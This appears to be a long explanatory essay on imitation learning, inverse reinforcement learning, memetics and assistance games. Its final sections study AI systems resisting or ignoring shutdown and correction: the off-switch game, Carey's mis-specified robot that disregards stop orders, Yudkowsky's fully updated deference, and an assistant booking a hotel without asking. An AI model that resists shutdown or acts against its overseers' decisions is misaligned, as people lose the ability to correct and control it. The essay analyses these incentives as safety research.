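Applying inverse reinforcement learning to robots meant handling continuous movement and unknown transition rules, which make the backward pass impractical. Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL, 2016) offers one solution by applying generative adversarial networks to behaviour. In these networks, one neural network produces imitations and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real examples.

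GAIL compares the learner's occupancy with the demonstrator's. A policy's occupancy is how often it takes each action in each state, with later moments counting for less. Ho and Ermon explain that the learner shouldn't match the demonstrator's occupancy exactly, because it would then have to avoid every situation missing from the finite record, which in a large environment is most of them. GAIL therefore matches the occupancies only approximately. The discriminator D learns to give high scores to the demonstrator's state–action pairs and low scores to the learner's, and the learner uses reinforcement learning to raise its own scores.

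Suppose the learner starts out crossing the lawn half the time. The best discriminator scores each action by dividing the walker's frequency by the sum of the walker's and the learner's. The lawn scores 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.50), or about 0.19, and the path scores 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50), or about 0.64, so the learner takes the path more often. Once it crosses the lawn on 12 per cent of mornings, both scores are 0.5. The discriminator can no longer distinguish the learner from the walker, and the scores no longer show any dislike of grass.

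GAIL therefore copies behaviour well without yielding a usable reward, and writers classify it differently. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) presents it as equivalent to solving an IRL problem and then finding the best policy for the resulting reward. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not consider it fully IRL, because it does not recover the reward. Both descriptions are accurate, since the reward appears in the derivation but the algorithm learns the policy directly.

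Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward would survive training. In their method, AIRL, the discriminator has the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

D includes the learner's own probability π, so the discriminator can reach 0.5 only if exp(f) equals π. At the fork, f ends up at log 0.88 for the path and log 0.12 for the lawn, or about −0.13 and −2.13. These scores still differ by 2, so f preserves the walker's preference for the path.

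These numbers measure how far the value of each action, −3 for the path and −5 for the lawn, falls below the soft value of standing at the fork, −2.87. They mix the immediate penalty for walking on grass with the value of where each route leads. AIRL is meant to separate the two by training g to represent the reward and h, the shaping term, to represent the value of each state. Kang (2026) stresses in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the total, f, contains only the demonstrator's choice probabilities. Recovering the reward therefore depends on how f is split, and the split is reliable only under restrictive conditions, such as a reward that doesn't depend on the action. Kang also notes that adversarial training can be unstable and that the learner has to keep trying out its policy in the environment.

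### The economists' version

Rust's model of the bus engines leads to the same equations. Economists call this kind of model dynamic discrete choice. It adds a shock ε to each route's value to represent whatever the walker knows and the observer doesn't. The entropy version of IRL has no shocks and instead gives the walker a bonus for keeping their choices varied. Kang proves that the two are statistically the same model.

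For the economists' side, assume that the shocks are independent, average zero and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that often describes the largest of many random numbers. The walker picks the action with the highest sum Q(s, a) + ε(a). The probability of picking action a is then exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)), where 1/β is the scale of the shocks. The expected value of that highest sum is (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)).

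On the entropy side, the walker chooses probabilities q(a) to maximise

Σ q(a)Q(s, a) − (1/β) Σ q(a) log q(a)

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives the same formula for q, and substituting that formula back into the expression gives the same value for the state. Both versions therefore lead to the soft Bellman equation. This equation has only one solution, because applying its right-hand side to any two guesses multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ. A given reward therefore produces the same Q, policy and distribution of trajectories in both versions, so nobody can tell from a record of states and actions which version produced it.

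Tran and colleagues add transport research as a third field, because its recursive logit model, which treats a journey as a series of choices between roads, uses the same recursion. But they warn against interpreting the quantities as interchangeable. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason for people to care about the entropy of their own choices.

Suppose the park fences the lawn so that the walker has to use the path, and take β = 1 and c = 4. If the crossings respond to real shocks, the walker loses the option of crossing on dry days, and the value of the fork falls from −2.87 to −3, a loss of about 0.13 steps a morning. If the crossings are mistakes, each leaves the walker two steps worse off, and preventing them saves about 0.24 steps a morning. Whether the fence helps therefore depends on why the walker crosses, even though the record and the inferred dislike of grass are the same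 in both cases.

### Estimating without repeated planning

Economists and machine learning researchers also share a computational problem. Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation again for every candidate reward. According to Rawat and Rust, each step of the usual solver takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states, so with ten times as many states, each step takes a thousand times as long.

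In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid solving the whole problem for every guess at the reward. The difference between two actions' Q values can be calculated from their log-odds, so the recorded choice frequencies already contain much of what the solver would compute. An analyst can estimate those frequencies first and then, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, solve a few linear systems just once. However, errors in the estimated frequencies carry over into the reward, and the method still requires an estimate of the transition rules. Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt later removed the need for that estimate by using the recorded next states directly.

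Recent estimators combine these ideas with neural networks. They work offline, from a fixed record, which matters when a half-trained policy can't be tried on people, such as patients or bus passengers. One of them, GLADIUS (Kang and colleagues, 2025), learns Q directly, so the analyst doesn't have to guess a reward and solve the decision problem for it. One part of its objective makes the recorded choices probable, which fixes the differences between Q values in each state. The other part fixes their overall level by requiring the soft Bellman equation to hold for one "anchor" action whose reward the analyst knows, such as doing nothing.

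The second part cannot be measured directly, because a record shows only one next state for each action. The squared error computed from that state equals the true squared error plus γ² times the variance of the next state's value. A learner that minimised this total could lower it by making its values for different states artificially similar. GLADIUS trains a second network to predict the average value of the next state and uses it to subtract the variance term. Subtracting γ times that average from Q then gives the reward. Kang and colleagues prove that the procedure converges, assuming the networks can represent the right answer and satisfy certain technical conditions during training.

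*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) breaks the problem into standard parts, starting with behavioural cloning by an ordinary classifier. The logarithm of the cloned policy, log π, is already a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. At the fork, this reward is −0.13 for the path and −2.13 for the lawn, and the reward for coffee is zero. The analyst then supplies a constraint, such as a known average reward in each state, and a series of regressions finds the one equivalent reward that satisfies it.

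The same paper proves that the second step is sometimes unnecessary. As long as the transition rules and the discount stay fixed, log π gives the same differences in value between any two policies as the reward that satisfies the constraint. An analyst can therefore stop after cloning if they only want to know which of two routes the walker would prefer in the park as it is, but they need the second step to predict what happens when the café moves.

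A good fit to the observed behaviour doesn't validate the soft model or the reward estimated from it. The model can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, including the policy of someone who isn't maximising anything. The estimators will still return a definite reward for that person, but that reward may not match anything the person wants.

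## The case for copying without modelling intent

People often do useful things without knowing what makes them useful. Suppose a cook always boils kidney beans hard for ten minutes before simmering them, because the cook's mother did. Raw kidney beans contain a toxin that boiling destroys and gentle simmering may not. The cook has never heard of the toxin, so an observer who inferred that the cook was trying to avoid it would be wrong. Someone who just copies the recipe will still be safe.

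Memetics is a theory of how practices like this arise and spread. It began with *Memes* (Dawkins, 1976), the closing chapter of the biologist Richard Dawkins's book *The Selfish Gene*. Dawkins argued that evolution requires a replicator, and that genes are only one example. A replicator is a unit that exists in many copies, with occasional errors, and that influences how many more copies appear. He coined the word "meme" for a replicator that passes from person to person by imitation, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots. Memes are "selfish" only in the figurative sense that those that spread best become common, whether or not they benefit anyone.

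### How practices improve when nobody understands them

New versions of a meme come from mistakes and from people combining old memes. Dawkins's example of a mistake comes from "Auld Lang Syne". Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but almost everyone now sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins suggests that the extra words spread because the "s" and "k" in "sake" are easy to hear. A child who doesn't know the song picks out those sounds even if only one person in the room is singing them, and sings the wrong words next time. The child is trying to sing the right version and doesn't prefer the new one. Dawkins proposed testing the idea by getting a few people to sing "God saves our gracious Queen" and seeing whether it caught on.

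Boiling the beans could have become standard in a similar way. Suppose families at first boil them for different lengths of time, for no particular reason. Guests sometimes ask for the recipe if they enjoy the meal, but not if they fall ill. After enough dinners, most of the recipes in circulation include a hard boil, even though the guests who selected them had no idea what they were selecting for.

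The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this kind of achievement "competence without comprehension". In *Evolution and Memes* (2001), the psychologist Susan Blackmore, the most prominent defender of memetics, quotes his description of evolution as producing "Design out of Chaos without the aid of Mind".

The bean recipe got better for the people eating it because their health affected which versions spread. Other practices spread despite doing harm. In *Gene and Meme* (2024), Blackmore describes a study by Hofhuis and Boudry of the witch trials in Trier, Germany. The persecutors didn't profit, the trials were slow and expensive, and contemporary accounts describe misery on all sides. Hofhuis and Boudry concluded that the beliefs about witches looked designed, although nobody seems to have designed them and nobody gained much from them.

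Improvements can only accumulate if people copy accurately enough. Suppose a new version of a recipe attracts 10 per cent more copiers than the old one, but some forget what was new and go back to cooking the old version. If more than about 9 per cent forget, the new version dies out, because 1.1 × 0.91 is only just above 1. Dawkins admitted in 1976 that he was on "shaky ground" here, since people change almost every idea they pass on.

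### Why Blackmore insists on imitation

In *The meme's eye view*, Blackmore restricts memes to what people copy by imitation, because of a "suspicion" that no other kind of learning can sustain evolution. The blue tits that learned to open milk bottles in twentieth-century England illustrate the reason. One bird's torn foil top probably drew another bird's attention to the bottle, and the second bird then used the pecking and tearing it already used on bark. It learned where to peck but copied no technique, so if the first bird had found a better way of tearing foil, the improvement would not have been passed on.

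Emulation has the same weakness. A guest who tastes the bean soup and tries to make something equally good by their own method may well succeed, but they might leave out the hard boil.

In *Evolution and Memes*, Blackmore defines imitation as copying that can support evolution, and memes as whatever such copying transmits. Which kinds of learning qualify is still an empirical question, even though the definitions look circular. Kevin Laland and John Odling-Smee, for example, think every form of social learning could pass on memes.

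### The folded boat

Blackmore also distinguishes between copying a product and copying the instructions for making it. She was born with two fingers fused together, but her children have ordinary hands because they inherited genes, not the shape of her hand. Someone who learns a song by ear copies a product, including any wrong notes. A DVD factory presses every disc from one original, so a scratch on one disc doesn't appear on the next. In culture the two often mix. Blackmore's example is a pumpkin soup. A cook can pass on the recipe by demonstration, by phone or on paper, or someone can taste the soup and work out how the cook made it. Working out the recipe from the taste is an inverse problem, like IRL, but it recovers a recipe instead of a reward.

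In his foreword to Blackmore's *The Meme Machine* (1999; also in the Spanish edition, *La máquina de los memes*, 2000), Dawkins used this distinction to answer the worry about accuracy. When he was nine, his father taught him to fold a square of paper into a Chinese junk. Dawkins taught his friends, and the skill spread around the school "with the speed of measles" (*The Selfish Meme*, Time, 1999). His father had learned it at the same school 25 years earlier, in a craze that the matron started.

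Dawkins imagines two chains of 20 children. In one, the first child copies a drawing of a junk, the second copies the first child's drawing, and so on. Each drawing resembles the one before, but the last looks nothing like the first. In the other, each child teaches the next to fold a paper junk. Sometimes a child forgets a step, and every later boat is wrong. But Dawkins predicts that in most chains of this kind, the twentieth boat is about as good as the first. If the fifth child is clumsy and makes a lopsided boat, the sixth can still make a straight one.

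A simple model shows why. Let x be the distance between a feature of the boat and where it ought to be, and let e be each child's own random error, with an average of zero. Then

drawing: x(next) = x(previous) + e

folding: x(next) = e

Errors accumulate in the drawings, so after 20 copies the typical error is √20, or about 4.5, times that of a single copy. In the folded boats, the typical error never exceeds that of a single copy. Forgotten steps do accumulate, however, because later children cannot restore them. If each child had a 5 per cent chance of losing a step, only 36 per cent of chains would still have every step after 20 children.

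Dawkins had not carried out the experiment, so these are predictions. He reasons that the sixth child would assume the teacher meant to fold the corners exactly to the centre, and so would ignore the crooked result. The children don't need a common language. Dawkins adds the case of an English apprentice who learns by watching a Japanese carpenter. If the carpenter hits his thumb, the apprentice doesn't copy that, and he doesn't reproduce each swing of the hammer either. He works out that the rule is to keep hitting the nail until its head is flush with the wood.

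This defends the claim that memes are copied accurately by assuming that the learner can read some intentions. The apprentice has inferred what the carpenter is trying to do with the nail, which is a small goal, though he may not know what the carpenter is building or why anyone wants it.

### Sperber's objection

The anthropologist Dan Sperber based a general criticism on this in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000). He argues that similar items can follow one another in a causal chain without being copied in the sense memetics requires. For B to be a copy of A, A has to cause B, B has to resemble A in the relevant ways, and the information that makes B resemble A has to come from A.

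Sperber compares a chain of people copying a random scribble with a chain copying a slightly crooked five-pointed star. The scribble degenerates, while the star becomes more regular. The star chain is stable because everyone recognises the star and draws the one they already know. Each drawing prompts the next but supplies little of its shape, so the third condition fails. Sperber makes a similar point about grammar, which children work out from the sentences they hear without anyone teaching them the rules.

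In the junk example, the objection is that the sixth child straightens the folds using knowledge the fifth child didn't provide. The child already knows what a neat fold looks like and that people who fold paper usually mean to fold it neatly. In the model, folding removes old errors because each child aims at the correct position, but the model doesn't specify where the child's idea of that position comes from. One test would be to start a chain with a teacher who deliberately folds the corners to a point off the centre. Later boats would keep the offset if the target came from the demonstrations, and the folds would drift back to the centre if it came from the children.

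Memeticists have two replies. The first, from Dawkins, is that self-correction makes transmission more accurate. People make fewer errors copying a star if they already know its shape, or repeating a sentence if they recognise its words. This explains why prior knowledge helps, but not where the information comes from, which was Sperber's question.

Maarten Boudry's reply, which Blackmore adopts in *Gene and Meme*, does address it by distinguishing between evoking information the receiver already has and extracting information that is new to them. A shout of "fire" that sends people running evokes a response they already had. The words in a piece of news may all be familiar, but their order is new, so the listener extracts new information. For Boudry, extraction counts as replication however much prior knowledge and inference it takes.

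On this account, the star is mostly evoked and the junk is mostly extracted, because a child who has never seen a junk folded may know what a neat fold is but has to learn the 20 or 30 folds and their order from the teacher. Sperber's argument therefore shows that a stable chain doesn't prove copying, and Boudry's shows that inference doesn't rule it out.

Under Boudry's definition, inferring a goal can itself be a way of replicating it. If an observer infers from the walker's route through the park that the walker dislikes grass, that information is new to the observer and comes from the walker. This broad form of memetics conflicts with IRL only if a memeticist also claims that learners don't infer goals.

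### What memeticists say about intentions

None of the three main authors makes that claim without qualification. In 1976, Dawkins said little about how imitation works, except that he was using the word "in the broad sense", but he already assumed that copying an idea involves understanding it. He described the meme for Darwin's theory as whatever all the brains that understand the theory have in common. By the time he wrote the foreword, his argument relied on learners working out what their teachers meant.

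In a passage that The Marginalian (2013) reproduces, Dawkins later recalled a prayer that boys at his school learned from one another by sound alone, without understanding it or seeing it written down. The words gradually turned into nonsense. Dawkins thinks that if the boys had understood them, the meaning would have had a "normalizing" effect. This is an anecdote, but it suggests that copying without any comprehension is often too inaccurate to preserve much. A learner may still need to understand only the parts, since a boy who knew every word could repeat the prayer perfectly without knowing why anyone says it.

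Blackmore mostly sets intentions aside. In *The meme's eye view*, she considers whether an action represents anything irrelevant to its role as a replicator. But in *Evidence for memetic drive?* (2005), a set of replies to other researchers, she writes that no meme theorist is likely to dismiss human goals as irrelevant to how memes evolve. She gives the example of aircraft designers, who recombine existing wing shapes, engines and seating plans to meet their goals. Most designs are never built, and the rest succeed or fail partly for reasons nobody planned, such as the price of oil. Her claim that the designers' goals don't fully explain the aircraft is compatible with designers having goals and other people recognising them.

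Dennett is claiming that the process that produces a design can be mindless, even if everyone taking part in it is thinking. He is also known for the "intentional stance", which means predicting what someone will do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, so it would be odd to cite him as an opponent of inferring intentions.

### Where memetics stands now

Few researchers who study cultural evolution support memetics. Far more work on gene–culture coevolution, also called dual-inheritance theory, which treats the capacity for culture as an adaptation that ultimately serves genes. Two of its leading proponents, Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, deny that cultural variants are replicators, partly because people copy them imprecisely. *Gene and Meme* objects that a replicator doesn't have to be perfect, and that selection would have nothing to work on without errors. *The Trouble with Memes*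 makes a criticism closer to Sperber's, that people rarely transmit culture accurately and that what they pass on changes constantly to fit how human minds work.

Blackmore acknowledges that many researchers doubt meme theory is useful, and mentions a 2020 paper by Chvaja concluding that it has failed. Her boldest hypothesis is that competition between memes drove the growth of the human brain. She predicted that the brain areas that differ most between humans and chimpanzees would be those involved in imitation. She welcomed findings by Iacoboni that fitted this prediction, but conceded that they have many other possible explanations. Dawkins never claimed as much. In the 1989 notes to his chapter, he was unsure whether culture has what Darwinian evolution requires, and in Time he said the meme's original purpose was negative, to show that genes needn't be the only replicators.

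The idea that practices can improve without anyone understanding them is better supported than memetics itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* discusses challenges to the view that natural selection requires replicators. The bean recipe can improve as long as cooks keep most of what they learn and safer versions spread more, whether the cooks copy each step or reconstruct some of it.

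### What each kind of learner takes from the walker

Copying instructions falls between copying an action and inferring a reward. Suppose three learners watch the walker in the park. One copies the movements, one copies the instructions and one uses IRL.

| | Copies the movements | Copies the instructions | Infers the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What passes to the learner | Each step, as the walker took it | "Turn left at the fork and follow the path" | A high reward for the café and a penalty for grass |
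| What the learner must represent | Situations and movements | The steps, and what counts as doing each one properly | A reward, the transition rules and a behavioural model |
| The walker stumbles once | Stumbles too | Ignores it, if it looks like a slip | Treats it as noise, if the model allows for noise |
| The walker makes the same mistake every day | Copies it | Copies it | Usually takes it for a preference |
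| The path shifts slightly | May end up on the grass | Follows the path | Plans a new route |
| The café moves | Turns left | Turns left | Heads for the new address |

Behavioural cloning only partly fits the first column, because a clone trained on many demonstrations can average out a stumble. The person copying instructions can ignore the stumble after a single demonstration, but has to recognise that the walker didn't mean to do it.

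The learner that inferred a reward has a clear advantage over the other two when the café moves, but the beans are harder for it. Suppose an IRL learner describes each recipe only by its flavour and how long it takes, and the hard boil adds ten minutes without improving the flavour. The learner has to infer either that the cook enjoys spending time at the stove or that the boiling is a mistake. If it infers that the boiling is a mistake, it will plan a quicker soup that could make people ill, whereas someone who copied the recipe would keep boiling the beans.

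Giving the IRL learner a feature for whether the beans have boiled would solve this, because the cook always boils them and the learner would infer a high reward for boiling. But both the IRL learner and the copier would also boil tinned beans, which the factory has already cooked. To know when boiling is unnecessary, a learner needs to know what boiling does to the toxin, which is a fact about the transition rules that the cook can't reveal by demonstration.

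## The case for staying uncertain about the goal

An imitation learner learns a policy and an IRL learner learns a reward, and both usually act as if what they learned were certain. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues at Berkeley think a machine should instead stay uncertain about the reward and keep treating the person's behaviour as evidence about it.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in inferring someone's reward and then maximising it. One is that the machine would adopt the person's wants as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but it shouldn't want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot a permanent objective of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

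The other flaw is that IRL assumes the person acts as if the robot weren't there. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot would ask what the buttons do.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace IRL's passive observer with a game for two players, which they call cooperative IRL and later writers usually call an assistance game. It has states s, actions a_H for the person and a_R for the robot, transition rules, a discount γ and a single reward that both players receive:

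R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The parameter θ represents what the person wants. The game starts with a first state and a value of θ drawn at random from a distribution that the person and the robot both know, but only the person sees θ. On each turn, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. Nobody has to program the robot to learn or tell the person to teach, because learning and teaching both raise the reward the two players share.

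Suppose a robot is fetching a drink for the walker in the park and estimates a 60 per cent chance that the walker wants coffee and a 40 per cent chance of tea. The right drink is worth 10, the wrong one is worth nothing, and asking first subtracts 1. Fetching coffee straight away is worth 6 on average and asking first is worth 9, so the robot asks. If it were 95 per cent sure of coffee, fetching it straight away would be worth 9.5 and the robot wouldn't ask.

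Uncertainty changes the robot's behaviour here only because the robot can learn more. If it could get no further evidence, it would plan for the average of the candidate rewards, as in Bayesian IRL, and behave just like a robot that was certain of that average.

### Planning over beliefs

Games where each player has private information are usually extremely hard to solve, since each player has to allow for everything the other might have seen. In an assistance game, the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. On each turn, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the person a rule listing an action for every possible θ. The person takes the action listed for their own θ, and the coordinator uses that action to update the probability of each possible θ.

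This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single agent that can't see the whole state. The robot doesn't need to remember the full history, because some optimal plan depends only on the current state and the current probabilities over θ.

The number of possible rules makes the coordinator's problem hard to compute. If the person has 4 possible actions and θ has 10 possible values, the coordinator has to consider 4¹⁰ rules, or about a million, on every turn. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person already has full information. Their method also works for people who aren't perfectly rational.

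A solution of this kind describes the best the two players could do if they agreed on their policies in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such an agreement.

### Why acting well is not the best way to teach

In a small example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

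A person who ignores the robot makes two staples when θ is below 0.5, two paperclips when it is above 0.5, and one of each only when it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this will respond to two staples by making 90 more. If θ is 0.49, those 90 staples are worth 45.9, but 50 of each would be worth 50. The person can get the robot to make 50 of each by making one of each, which lowers the value of their own turn by only 0.02.

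Making one of each is worth 1 + 50 = 51, while making two staples is worth 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ). The person should therefore make one of each when θ is above 41/92 and, by the same reasoning, below 51/92, which is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Except when θ is exactly 0.5, a person in that range does better by giving a slightly worse demonstration.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid where some areas are worth more than others. For the first half of each run, a demonstrator steered the robot while it learned by maximum-entropy IRL. For the second half, the robot acted alone from a random starting position. One demonstrator collected as much reward as possible, typically by going straight to the best spot and staying there. The other gave up some reward to follow a path whose features were close to the average expected under the true reward, so it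 visited several good areas.

Over 500 randomly chosen rewards, with either 3 or 10 features, the teaching demonstrator did significantly better on every measure. The robot inferred a reward closer to the true one and, when acting alone, lost less reward. This held even though teaching violated the robot's assumption that the demonstrator was only trying to collect reward. The robot learned best when it assumed the demonstrator was moderately noisy. It learned nothing if it assumed random behaviour, and if it assumed perfection, too many rewards predicted the same path.

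Both demonstrators were programs, and the one that taught knew which algorithm the robot used. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that experienced users will also teach this way, but the experiment didn't test this.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows why a learner may need such help. Suppose turning left is the single best action for a walker heading to the café, while a walker heading to the library could equally well turn left or go straight on. If both destinations are equally likely at first, seeing a perfectly rational walker turn left raises the probability of the café only to two thirds. The paper proposes a single round of reasoning about teaching, in which the person picks an action that would inform an ordinary IRL learner and the robot interprets the action as chosen for that purpose.

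### Treating a written reward as evidence

People also tell machines what they want by writing a reward function, and they often leave things out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the written reward as further evidence about the intended one.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route. But Alice designed the reward for places without lava, where any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour, so the missing penalty is not evidence that lava is safe.

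The method assumes that Alice probably chose a reward that works well where she expected to use it. If w is a candidate for the weights she intended and w̃ the weights she wrote, then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature count of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment, and β is the robot's estimate of how good Alice is at designing rewards. The lava count in φ̃ is zero, so the lava weight drops out of w·φ̃, and the robot's belief about lava stays at its prior. As a practical approximation, the robot can run maximum-entropy IRL as if it had seen β demonstrations, each with feature counts φ̃.

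The robot then has to act despite its uncertainty about the goal. Suppose it considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely, and crossing one square of lava would save four steps, each with a reward of −1. The average lava weight is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. Crossing could reduce the total reward by 10, while the detour reduces it by 4, so the robot goes round.

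In simulations, this robot reliably avoided lava when it had a sensor for each type of terrain. It also avoided lava when it had only 50 raw measurements per square, none of which was a lava detector. All the methods did much worse when the robot first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid pleasant surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. They expect asking the designer follow-up questions to work better. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the intended reward.

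### The off-switch argument

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist being switched off, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) argues that uncertainty about the objective can reverse this incentive.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that it thinks is worth +4 to a person with probability 0.6 and −6 with probability 0.4. It has three options:

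- Act without asking, which is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and let the person veto it by switching the robot off. If the person knows what the action is worth to them, they allow it when it is worth +4 and veto it when it is worth −6. This is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that letting a rational person decide whether to switch the robot off is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its planned action could be either good or bad. The person's veto is useful because it depends on the action's value. If the switch were triggered at random, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it enabled.

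The advantage shrinks as the robot grows more confident, and it can disappear if the person makes mistakes. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with the same probability whether the action is good or bad:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring, no errors | Value of deferring, 10% errors | Error rate above which the robot acts without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
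| 60% | 0 | 2.4 | 1.92 | 50% |
| 80% | 2 | 3.2 | 2.76 | 27% |
| 95% | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.39 | 7% |
| 99% | 3.9 | 3.96 | 3.56 | 1.5% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose belief about the action's value U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows the action. Deferring then beats the robot's next-best option by

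Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

The first term is the benefit of the person's knowledge, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's approval depends on the action's value. The second term is the loss from interference, where C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess.

The robot sometimes shouldn't defer to a person, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. Designers also can't guarantee obedience by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows too little about what people want can't choose useful actions to propose. In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

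In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) find that uncertainty remains necessary for a robot to leave its switch alone when the person has limited rationality. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) shows that uncertainty isn't sufficient, using the example of an assistant called Rob that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. Rob assigns equal probability to every value of the booking from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if the user's answer is always right. If the answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so an error rate of just over 1.2 per cent is enough to make Rob book without asking.

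Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. Rob never loses by hearing the user's answer if it can ignore the answer, but deferring means being bound by it. At an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob would listen and then book the hotel whatever the user said. Neth grants that this can be sensible if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch argument was supposed to spare designers from specifying the right reward, and they now have to specify the right prior, which may be just as hard.

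### When the prior is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove the incentive to defer. In its example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign.

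A robot with the error estimates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing the person tells it about θ changes its choice, and it ignores an order to shut down for the same reason. In 5 per cent of cases, the error coincides with θ = 1. These cases lower the average payoff by 2.5, and the others could raise it by at most 1.9, so the person would be better off without the robot.

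Separate code that shuts the robot down on command does better, because the person can order the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys. This is worth 0.9 on average. Even this fails if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the place where the switch works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down also fails, because a large enough reward makes a correctly programmed robot switch itself off too. Carey concludes that uncertainty about the reward is "no substitute for a working shutdown button", and recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the robot has no incentive to remove.

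Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a broader objection known as the problem of fully updated deference. A robot defers because the person knows something it doesn't. If the robot can learn this by watching or asking, it will eventually have no reason to defer, and a robot that foresees this has a reason to avoid being switched off in the meantime.

Suppose the designers of the drinks robot allowed for only two possibilities, coffee and tea, but the walker wants to be left alone. While the robot is unsure which drink to bring, it may take a shout of "Stop!" as a sign that it has picked the wrong one. Once it has learned that the walker prefers coffee to tea, the shout can't change its mind, because the walker wants a drink under every reward the robot considers possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a related limitation in the off-switch paper.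 In their game, the switch is the robot's only source of information, and a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

In an exchange with Yudkowsky published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Russell argued that a robot could become certain of a terrible reward only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero, which they should never do. He added that "keep observing" is an action the person may want to veto, so the off-switch argument still applies unless the robot is sure that the person would allow it. He also argued that if the prior excludes the true reward but includes one that differs by only 0.1 per cent, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit.

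Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops deferring once it expects no further evidence worth collecting, which can happen well before it is certain. He also thinks that any learning rule people currently know how to state would settle on an average reward far from what people value. Although a perfect rule would produce a machine that doesn't need correcting, a nearly perfect rule would not make the machine accept correction. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement depends on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence can correct.

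If the prior includes the true reward and the robot interprets the evidence correctly, it stops deferring only once it has learned what the person wants, and switching it off would then usually be a mistake. The objection therefore matters when the prior or the behavioural model is wrong, which is also when people most need the switch. Russell's advice to rule nothing out is sound but hard to follow. As Carey points out, no computer can reason exactly about every possible reward, so its designers have to leave some out. Russell's last reply also assumes that a small error in the reward leads to a small loss, which isn't always true because nearly identical rewards can produce very different behaviour.

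*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that a robot in an assistance game can be unsure which utility function a person has, but not whether the person has one. A wider prior wouldn't answer this objection. If some human values can't be traded off against one another, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, the θ that the robot is trying to learn doesn't exist.

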